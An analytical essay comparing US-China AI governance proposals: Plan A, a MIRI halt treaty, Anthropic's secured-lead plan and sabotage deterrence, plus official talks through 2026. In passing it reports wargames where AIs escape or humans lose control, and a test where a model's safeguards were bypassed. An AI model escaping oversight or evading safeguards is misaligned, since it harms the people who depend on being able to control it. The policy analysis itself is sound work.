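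The team's games also suggest that a change of president is a weak point. Kokotajlo says they have run about 100 exercises, and about ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. Those games went much better on average than the others. But in roughly two of them, the governments restricted compute without seeing how companies used it, alignment research made little progress, and a new American administration then ended the slowdown and lost control of the AIs. In most of the other games, the players raced. Sometimes they agreed to shut everything down, but usually only after an AI had escaped or something similar had happened, which was too late.

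The estimates for collapse and catastrophe are hard to reconcile. Kokotajlo thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race like the present one. If every broken deal restarted such a race, collapse alone would bring at least a 24 per cent chance of disaster, well above his 15 per cent estimate for catastrophe. Perhaps governments could repair many of the impairments, or perhaps his figure assumes that the deal mostly holds. He doesn't consider collapse the most likely way for the plan to fail, and worries more that regulators will approve an AI they wrongly think is safe while the deal is still in force, especially in its early years.

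### Would both sides accept the same terms?

Friedman's main objection is that even if both countries fear runaway AI, they would still have to agree on how to divide power, including who stays ahead, who gets the research and who sets the ceiling. Plan A appeals to China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by inspectors. In Putnam's terms, the two countries' win-sets may not overlap, and Friedman argues that better monitoring can't change that.

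Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, which the scenario's deal locks in. Negotiators could adjust either part until both sides were satisfied. This answer is reasonable because two sides that value two goods differently can agree to trade them even when they couldn't agree on how to split one.

But he weakens it by adding that China is probably stealing the algorithms already, so the United States would lose little by publishing them. If that is true, China would also gain less from publication. Chinese companies would still benefit from complete and legal access, but perhaps not enough for their government to accept permanent inferiority in chips after years of trying to escape dependence on American ones.

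Verification can make a deal acceptable when both sides like the terms but don't trust each other to keep them. Friedman is right that it can't do so when one side dislikes the terms themselves. Suppose Washington values no deal at 0, a deal that China honours at +10 and a deal that China secretly breaks at −50. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of cheating, the deal is worth −8 and Washington refuses. Inspections that reduce the chance to 5 per cent raise the value to +7. But if Washington values even a deal that China honours at −2, because it gives away too much of the US lead, perfect inspections can't raise the value above −2.

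Much therefore depends on whether American leaders would want an honest tie. Kokotajlo gives three reasons they should: they might lose control of the AI themselves, whoever commanded a superintelligence might end American democracy, and a frightened rival might start a war. He thinks any one of these should be enough, but admits the argument is weakest for presidents and the heads of AI companies, who may hope to end up in command and whose consent a deal would need. When asked which country was less likely to want a deal, he said probably the United States.

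He doesn't think Beijing wants a deal yet either, because its leaders probably believe that time is on their side. AI 2040 predicts that they will reconsider once they understand what is at stake. Friedman objects that this treats disagreement as ignorance, since Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control.

Friedman also doubts that either state could carry out its part. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, and the United States is better at independent auditing and credible legal limits. Plan A needs each country to acquire the other's strengths within a few years, and an American president can't simply command Congress, the courts and private companies. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went quickly from opposing almost all AI regulation to blocking the deployment of Anthropic's Claude over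 fears that users could bypass its safeguards. This shows that political will can change fast, but blocking one company's product is much easier than reorganising an industry for a decade.

### Counting chips and trusting the count

Inspectors would check that the declared data centres obey the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. According to Friedman, the project concedes in its own assessment that much of the necessary equipment doesn't exist, and that core work on physical inspection and reliable reporting either hasn't started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

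When his interviewer raised a similar point, Kokotajlo answered that the deal could begin without new technology. Officials could visit the data centres and touch the chips to confirm that they were cold and switched off. A crash programme might then have the new monitored sites working within six to eighteen months. In the meantime, businesses would lose the AI services they relied on, and a president would face heavy pressure to turn the chips back on. The monitoring devices are therefore good value politically as well as financially, because if engineers had them ready, governments could slow down training without cutting off customers.

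In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also argues that near-term research and policy can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. He expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. Plan A avoids some of this resistance by focusing on data centres, but both militaries would still have to accept foreign auditors at sites that hold chips they use.

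*Introducing Plan A* describes the arrangement as "trustless", meaning that each side would be safe even if the other tried its hardest to cheat. Friedman disputes the word, arguing that governments would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the people judging the evidence and the inspectors, who might be spies. To prevent spying, Kokotajlo proposes a sealed device containing an AI auditor. The device would examine a data centre, report only whether the operator had broken the rules, and then be destroyed. Nobody has built one yet, and it would not settle whether the first declaration was complete.

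Even if Beijing honestly wanted a deal, it might be unable to account for chips smuggled into China. Washington would then suspect a secret project, and Beijing could not disprove it. Kokotajlo therefore argues that the United States should either enforce its export controls or repeal them. He says that, for a deal, it is more important for Beijing to know where China's chips are than for Washington to know.

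*AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that some chips will escape the count and relies on a covert project being too small to win. In the scenario, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world total is used for AI research, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth as much compute as the open research. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

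Kokotajlo adds an argument for readers who think this is too optimistic. If a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the huge open ones could do it in months, so anyone who fears covert projects should fear the present race even more. This is a good argument that the deal is safer than no deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would be safe. A hidden project could also read everything the open ones published and copy their algorithms, which is partly why AI 2040 prefers progress through more chips to better algorithms. Members of the team disagreed about covert projects while writing, and they remain quite uncertain.

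### Disputes without a referee

Plan A has no world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and monitor what other countries did. Suppose a Chinese company develops a method that lets AIs learn quickly on the job but breaks existing safety techniques. Foreign scientists and rival companies notice it in the published records and raise the alarm. The Chinese regulator decides the method is acceptable, but the US government disagrees.

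Kokotajlo says the two governments would then "yell at each other a bit". The United States might threaten tariffs or new export controls, and if it were frightened enough, it could destroy China's new compute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments need an agreed way to settle such disputes before either side resorts to destroying compute. It suggests the plan could otherwise amount to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also argues there is little reason to expect wise decisions when the outcome depends on bargaining power.

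Kokotajlo bases this cooperation on the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs kept in constant touch although their governments distrusted each other. He imagines hundreds of officials doing the same for AI, and hopes that their arguments will gradually turn into formal procedures. He also expects transparency to improve decisions. A company that wants approval will exaggerate how safe its system is, but its rivals will have the same information and a strong incentive to find the flaws.

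Leaving out the procedures probably makes the deal easier to adopt, because neither legislators nor party leaders would have to give a foreign body power over their companies. Kokotajlo is annoyed by critics who claim that he wants a global regulator. But leaving out the procedures also makes the deal harder to sustain, because in every serious disagreement each government would wait for the other to back down. The alliance he cites had a common military enemy and ended soon after that enemy was gone. Friedman would include third-party dispute resolution and fixed withdrawal periods from the start.

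### Data centres built to be destroyed

Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls mutual compute destruction a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that countries can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Plan A would make the sabotage easier and, its authors hope, bloodless. They want such a drastic measure because, as Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains, a broken deal could otherwise leave behind enough compute for a much faster and more dangerous race.

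Friedman thinks vulnerable data centres might encourage an attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, which gives leaders time to check whether an alarm is false. Leaders would not have that time if the enemy could switch off or seize their data centres at any moment. In a crisis, each government might hurry to strike first, before it lost the chance.

The opposite problem is that nobody would dare to use the switch. A government that destroyed its rival's new compute should expect to lose its own. If the world's compute doubled every year, half of it would be new after one year of the deal and 97 per cent after five. By 2036, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work, destroying the new compute would wipe out most of the economy and the dividend that people lived on. As the plan succeeded, both countries would have stronger reasons to keep the agreement,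 but the threat of punishment for breaking it would become less believable.

Kokotajlo wants using the switch to have very serious consequences, so that no country uses it over an ordinary quarrel. He accepts that governments might then not use it in an ambiguous case, for instance if American companies announced that they had found a safe path to superintelligence and other governments were unsure whether they had. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because governments would hold back only if the danger looked fairly small. That argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he thinks the plan is most likely to fail because they misjudge it.

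Putting the data centres abroad involves still more governments. Friedman complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations. As hosts, they would be inviting a powerful neighbour to send in troops if a deal between other countries broke down. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, the two governments can choose another country, and that many would welcome the money and influence. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might ask for a share in the data centres or the right to see what happens inside them.

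Kokotajlo may well be right that some country would volunteer to host the data centres. But the host would be a third party able to seize or disable them. He acknowledges this, and thinks the deal could plausibly fall through over who gets to destroy what. An American president would also have to explain to voters why the country's most valuable new industry was moving to Mongolia.

Other countries have leverage as well. *Introducing Plan A* describes the places outside the United States and China that make advanced chips as "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman says that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union, among others, would demand security guarantees, exemptions or access to technology. Some of them make chips or equipment the plan depends on, so his view seems more realistic.

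Tom Davidson, another critic, would avoid the stockpile by banning new data centres while letting algorithms improve. If the deal failed, companies would need time to build more compute before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he worries that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new methods are more likely than extra chips to break safety techniques. Extra compute would also let companies choose safer designs that are, say, ten times less efficient. Politically, Davidson's version would not require either government to accept the kill switches or the foreign sites, but it would presumably turn chipmakers and data-centre builders against the deal.

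### What the authors would now change

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start by regulating AI at home and then invite China to match it. Richard Ngo, another critic of the scenario, had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than the rivalry does. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and says Plan A was "too DC-brained" in assuming the United States couldn't act until China did. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do.

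A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that politicians will connect AI with China only if they already believe in a race to superintelligence, and that most don't. The reader also thinks a frightened government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to negotiate with Beijing.

As a tentative first step, Kokotajlo suggests limiting the share of compute that the leading companies may use for research and training. He guesses that they now use about half of it this way, and would cut this to 20 per cent, leaving 80 per cent for customers. He estimates that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Inspectors could check the limit fairly easily, because they would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing. Unlike most safety rules, the limit might also win support from customers, because they might pay less.

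He agrees with the ChinaTalk article that an American slowdown would hold back Chinese companies too, so China would catch up only slightly. He also thinks Beijing would take an offer more seriously from a government that had already restrained its own industry. Beijing might instead benefit from the slower American pace and sign nothing. But if Congress had already passed the limits, a president negotiating in Beijing would be much less likely to promise something that Americans then rejected, a danger Putnam calls involuntary defection.

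Another of his reasons is timing. The scenario's deal begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, which would make the deal too late. Domestic rules could start before negotiations.

This brings Kokotajlo closer to Friedman, who favours domestic legislation that can survive a change of leadership, followed by narrow commitments such as hotlines and limited access to declared civilian data centres. Friedman would treat Plan A as a possible endpoint, which countries might approach over many years as each agreement was shown to work. Kokotajlo doubts that they have many years, so how much of the bargain to attempt at once depends largely on a forecast of AI progress that neither man can verify.

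## Two alternatives: a treaty to halt superintelligence and a secured American lead

Plan A would let AI keep improving under a ceiling that both governments raise together. Two other proposals reject this compromise. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want both governments to halt work toward superintelligence. MIRI, a Californian group, argues that superintelligence built with today's methods would wipe out humanity. Anthropic wants the United States to lengthen its lead first and then talk to China from a position of strength.

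### A treaty to stop

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries under the treaty. At first the two would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. A technical body would count chips and review training plans, and either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country, partly because members could buy AI chips and outsiders could not. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, they suggest copying the arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

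The draft limits the total arithmetic used in a training run, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. It measures this in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps such as an addition or multiplication.

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
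| Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve in writing |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Companies already train well above these limits. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but no company could train another at that scale without a special exemption, proposed for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

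A site with 100,000 H100 chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, while 16 chips would take two years. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 anywhere, but requires every larger cluster to be in a declared site that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private owners.

Governments would have 120 days to register the larger clusters. Investigators would trace clusters much as in Plan A. Under the proposed timetable, they would find those of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years, well past the treaty's deadline. Inspectors would then check that the chips were only running existing models. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so engineers could fit slow cables that make training impractical. Where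 inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Smuggling makes it especially difficult to count China's chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. They estimate that 1,000 of these in one hidden building could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days, and they aren't sure that investigators could find a site that small. A single model trained this way would probably be harmless, because they set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. But if it were discovered, it could still look as if Beijing had cheated.

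### Why the treaty also restricts research

Limits on training would soon fail on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. By one estimate, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a forbidden model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 10²², the freely permitted amount, after about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3). A lab could then build, without asking anyone, a model as capable as one the treaty had outlawed four years earlier.

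The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training over small, scattered sites. The technical body would decide which of this work to forbid and which to monitor. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such oversight conceivable, but some 70,000 people attend the top conferences.

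The ban on research may be the hardest part of the treaty to sell. Plan A asks companies to publish their research, whereas the halt would forbid many of their researchers to continue it. In the United States, the ban would almost certainly be challenged in court. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret even when a private citizen produces it, but nobody knows whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case before the Supreme Court could decide. Beijing would have less trouble with its courts, but it would have to let American officials question its best scientists.

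### Cheating and leaving

A country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. If Washington wanted to inspect a suspicious site in China, Beijing would have to agree, and it could also reject individual inspectors. Enforcement between the two countries would therefore depend on what their intelligence services found and what each government was willing to do about it.

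The treaty's limit on searches was probably hard to avoid, because neither government would sign a treaty that let others search its territory at will. Like the lack of a referee in Plan A, this concession makes the deal easier to adopt but harder to sustain.

Leaving the treaty would be difficult. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so an American president who wanted to withdraw would first have to close the country's AI data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that these barriers may fail, and point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

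### Publishing a treaty that nobody will sign yet

The authors write that "there does not yet exist the political will" for their agreement. They also list its drawbacks: useful AI would go unbuilt, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, secrets could leak to inspectors, there would be some risk of authoritarian abuse, and the United States would give up its lead.

Scher and colleagues published anyway because they want governments to have a text ready when something frightens them into acting. They also want smaller measures to be planned as steps toward a halt. A hotline or a chip register is useful in itself, but officials might design it differently if they expected it to support a halt one day. And they think a halt could attract people who don't fear losing control of AI but do fear mass unemployment, war or a dangerous concentration of power. The 2026 conference version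 of the paper notes that tens of thousands of people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatures are a sign of interest, though signing a statement takes little effort.

They argue that governments would eventually consent because many experts see roughly a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI, and no leader who understood that risk would accept it. However, the evidence leaves leaders some room for doubt. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave less. A leader might also accept the 10 per cent figure and still believe that the other country would cheat. Friedman's complaint that Plan A treats disagreement as ignorance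 applies here too.

An appendix describes how governments might reach the treaty in stages, and presents this as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. First, the two leaders would promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and officials would begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate the bans and test the inspections only in the third stage. The full treaty would come fourth, followed by a long period of research on how to build superintelligence safely and, if that succeeded, its construction.

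Nearly everything that governments would find hard to accept comes in the third and fourth stages. A government could complete the first two without closing a single project, so completing them would be little evidence that it was ready to stop. The stages have no dates. Going slowly makes the treaty easier to accept but harder to enforce, because chips spread to more places and training gets cheaper while diplomats build trust. Companies might also build AI that can do much of the work of improving AI, and inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

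### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) takes the opposite view of what to fear most. It expects AI systems that amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, and asks whether democracies or the Chinese Communist Party will have the best ones.

In the first scenario, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American lab makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to repair their computer security and set the rules for AI. Most of the world runs on American systems, and the United States also gains leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance.

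In the second, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its companies sell cheap AI to much of the developing world, while the state uses AI to automate repression and to break into foreign infrastructure.

Anthropic argues that compute determines which of these happens. It cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In its view, Chinese labs have stayed close by getting around American export controls. Smugglers bring chips into China, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers there. Chinese companies also rent banned chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls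 cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Chinese labs also open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation.

Anthropic wants Washington to close these routes, tighten controls on chipmaking tools and promote American AI abroad. It competes with the labs these measures would hold back, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false.

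### Can export controls keep China behind?

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, had argued against the controls about a year earlier in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He says they have disrupted the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China into restricting rare earths and pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole chip supply chain at home. He adds that some supporters of the controls now say a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear, by which time very advanced AI would probably exist anyway. He also objects that Washington treats Chinese AI almost entirely as a military threat, when the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies working on things like health care.

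Anthropic's paper responds to two common versions of this argument. The first is that controls spur China to make its own chips. The paper answers that Beijing was spending heavily on this years before the controls began and still can't make enough good ones. The second is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. The paper answers that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so a shortage slows that work too. It also cites executives at Chinese labs who name the chip shortage as their main constraint. They may be right, but they also want to buy more chips, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage.

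The evidence so far supports Anthropic more strongly on chips than on models. Despite their huge advantage in compute, the leading American labs are only six to nine months ahead. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that ending distillation completely would give them a lead of about 13 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24. For a lead close to 24 months, Washington would also have to take away a large share of the compute that Chinese labs now use, or American labs would have to pull further ahead by using AI to speed up their own research.

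Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* offers a different reason for loosening the controls. If progress now comes mainly from useful applications, and the big models have become hard to tell apart, a lead in high-end chips is worth less. The piece notes that the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, and it rates the model as similar to American ones at coding. Assuming that China can't do without Nvidia is therefore risky. But Kimi K3's poor results in the government cyberattack tests of July 2026 seem to weaken the idea that leading models are interchangeable.

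Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes Anthropic's timetable in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the company now says 2028. Ding also doubts Anthropic's suggestion that a new model changes the military balance within weeks of its release. His research on earlier technologies found that armies took decades to absorb electricity, which changed their communications, transport and logistics more than their weapons. He adds that China is often slow to adopt technology. The share of Chinese businesses that use cloud computing is half the American share.

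The disagreement over export controls is largely about how fast AI will change the world. If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may only delay it while giving it a reason to hurry. A reader commenting on Ding's post replies that if AI can soon improve itself, a one-year lead could matter enormously, and complains that Ding hardly considers this possibility.

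### Does a lead buy safety?

Anthropic gives three safety reasons for seeking an American lead. First, if Chinese labs are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. A large lead would ease both problems. Second, Anthropic argues that American labs are more careful, so it is safer if they reach dangerous capabilities first. It reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Third, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and believes these talks go best when the United States is far ahead.

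The second part has the best evidence, though Anthropic's figures come from 2025 and early 2026, and safety habits can change. The first part is plausible but leaves out American competition. As an invented example, suppose the leading American company is 18 months ahead of China and one month ahead of its nearest American rival, and wants to spend four months testing a new system. When it finished, China would still be 14 months behind, but the American rival would be three months ahead. The company can't use its lead over China for testing without falling behind at home, unless a law or an agreement makes its American rivals wait too. Anthropic's own hopeful scenario has several American labs at the frontier.

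A large national lead might at least make such a law easier to pass. But the people Qian questioned in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the lead it would give up to be more cautious, although it has since called for the industry to slow down.

The claim about talks is partly right. A growing American lead should make Beijing more willing to accept a deal, but it also makes Washington less interested in one, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The lead therefore helps talks only if Washington intends to use it to get a deal.

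Ding raises two further doubts in ChinAI. He cites a mathematical model of AI races, by Armstrong and colleagues, in which extra competitors make an accident more likely in some conditions and less likely in others. The result concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of the leader's advantage, so it applies only loosely here, but it does weaken the assumption that closer competition is always more dangerous. His stronger, practical point is that tighter controls will make Beijing less willing to cooperate. The controls could be especially damaging if devices built into chips become a good way to check an agreement, because devices in Nvidia's chips could not monitor Chinese companies that had switched to Huawei's. Ding allows that the controls may still be justified, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

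The Cairo Review essay goes further, arguing that the controls block any worldwide agreement on AI safety, since no such agreement can work without China. Triolo notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race with China "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Triolo wants the two governments to set up a channel to discuss advanced AI, ease the controls on chips used only to run models, and bring Chinese companies into the industry's safety bodies. Yet Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in 2024, two years after the sweeping controls of October 2022. The controls evidently don't rule out every deal, though a narrow promise about nuclear command is much easier to make than an agreement about the whole industry.

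### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also try to restrain each other without signing anything. In March 2025 the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Plan A later adapted the idea for its data centres, which are built so that they can be destroyed.

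The reasoning resembles nuclear deterrence. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage through AI would feel gravely threatened. Stopping the project would do it less harm than living with the result, so it would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with a cyberattack to ruin a training run and, if necessary, escalating to missile strikes on the data centre. Since each side can foresee this, neither should try to gain such an advantage. Unlike a promise, this restraint doesn't depend on trust, and it requires no legislative ratification or inspections of foreign laboratories.

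It depends on each side seeing the attempt in time. Large data centres are easy to find, but satellite images can't show whether the AI running inside is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. The greatest danger might come from a better algorithm running on chips that everyone already knew about. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice big projects but worry that the services would miss a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers. If research moved as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, a warning that arrived a month late would be useless. The sabotage might also fail, as the American cyberattacks do in that story.

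Poor information can lead a government to attack needlessly as easily as it can lead it to miss a real bid for dominance. Nobody agrees on what counts as such a bid, and companies announce dramatic progress every few months. Triolo, writing shortly after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, fears that uncertainty about the other side's progress could lead either government to consider pre-emptive attacks on data centres. Leaders' beliefs about the race may matter more than who is ahead. He thinks Beijing might even move against Taiwan, the source of the best American chips, if it believed that American companies were nearing human-level AI. An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would strike the territory of a nuclear power, and neither government could be sure how far the retaliation would go.

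If the theory is right, it also counts against Anthropic's plan. Anthropic calls an overwhelming American advantage a powerful deterrent to aggression, but under mutual sabotage such an advantage would provoke an attack. If the United States led by 24 months at a time of very rapid progress, Beijing might think this was its last chance to act. Supporters of a secured lead would have to show either that China couldn't do serious damage or that it would believe American assurances about how the lead would be used.

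The halt treaty also relies on sabotage. Article 12 lets members use cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes against anyone building superintelligence, normally after sanctions and diplomacy have failed. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and other members promise not to retaliate. These rules should reduce the risk of misunderstanding. But the precedents cited for such attacks include the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that Washington or Beijing would keep a promise not to retaliate after missiles had hit its own soil.

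### What each plan asks for at home

| | Halt | Secured lead | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's agreement | Essential | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, but Beijing must believe the threat |
| Consent in the United States | President, Congress, armed forces, AI companies, chipmakers and researchers | President and Congress, against some chipmakers | President, armed forces and intelligence services |
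| Consent elsewhere | Nearly every country | Allies that make chips and chipmaking tools | None, though allies would share the danger |
| Later choice on which safety depends | Keeping the halt for as long as it takes, perhaps decades | Spending the lead on caution | Attacking only when the threat is real |

A halt needs far more consent than any other option, and needs nearly all of it at once. In the United States, Congress would have to create penalties for research and perhaps compensate the owners of chips the government took over. The armed forces would have to declare computing sites that have nothing to do with AI, although the draft treaty offers them lighter inspections. Investors who had paid for the data centres would lose most of their expected profits. Plan A would at least give these people a growing industry in return, while a halt would leave them with the models they already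 have.

A halt would freeze a race that China is losing. Under the draft treaty, members could by default sell AI chips to one another, so China could buy American chips again for permitted uses. Washington could still refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, because those sales need the agreement of the whole council. These terms may be more attractive than they first appear to a Chinese leader who doubts that his country can catch up, but American senators would have to accept two unpopular things, giving up the lead and reopening the chip trade.

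The secured lead is much closer than the treaty to what American politicians already want. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the loophole on rented chips, though by May the bill had not passed the Senate. Support in the White House is less certain, because the administration has been willing to loosen the controls in trade negotiations. Triolo describes two allies, Japan and the Netherlands, as unwilling participants in the American controls on chipmaking tools, and Anthropic's plan would ask them to give up still more business.

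But politicians can adopt this plan without agreeing to the caution that is supposed to follow. A member of Congress who votes to tighten the controls hasn't promised to regulate American labs when the lead reaches a year. Many people support the lead because they want to win, and they would have to start supporting restraint just as winning seemed close. The plan is fairly easy to adopt because it puts off the decision on which its value for safety depends. The halt requires that decision at the start, which is largely why nobody has adopted it.

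The two camps agree on some next steps. Scher and colleagues want the American government to start tracking AI chips now, study smuggling routes and develop security devices for the chips. Anthropic wants more money for enforcement against smugglers. A reliable record of where the chips are would help Washington keep them from China and help inspectors verify a treaty. Beijing would have good reason to assume that the tracking was meant to keep chips from China, especially if it came with tighter controls and no offer to talk.

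## The official talks, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

While researchers drafted scenarios and treaties, American and Chinese officials discussed much smaller steps. Their talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. By late November 2026, the talks had led to a written promise about nuclear weapons, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and a spoken understanding about other military decisions.

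### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

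The American delegation wanted to talk about the technical risks of advanced AI, and complained about its misuse, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls, the main Chinese complaint. The two governments issued separate statements afterwards, and the Biden administration never held a second session.

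Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and each government included this in its own written account of the meeting. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently. Neither leader signed anything, and neither account mentions inspections or follow-up.

The promise meant little change for either government. American policy since 2022 had already required a person to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and there was no sign that Beijing wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The wording also leaves a large gap, because a human could control the decision while relying on false information from an AI system. For example, a president might have only a few minutes to respond to a mistaken AI warning of incoming missiles.

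### Beijing, New York and Washington

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 and Xi came to Washington in September. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was at both summits, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The May summit doesn't seem to have started regular talks on AI, because China's Commerce Ministry described a September session as the first.

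That session took place in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. AI was one item in the eighth round of their trade consultations. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that four days later the Commerce Ministry's spokesman announced that He and Bessent had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism.

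Calling the new talks the first leaves out Geneva, or at least treats it as part of something else. Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 talks, while tariff negotiators lead the new ones. This helps because Bessent and He meet often and can take a problem straight to their leaders, but it also means a quarrel over soybeans or rare earths could stop the discussion of AI. Neither man runs an army, a laboratory or an intelligence service, and an agreement about AI accidents would need the cooperation of all three.

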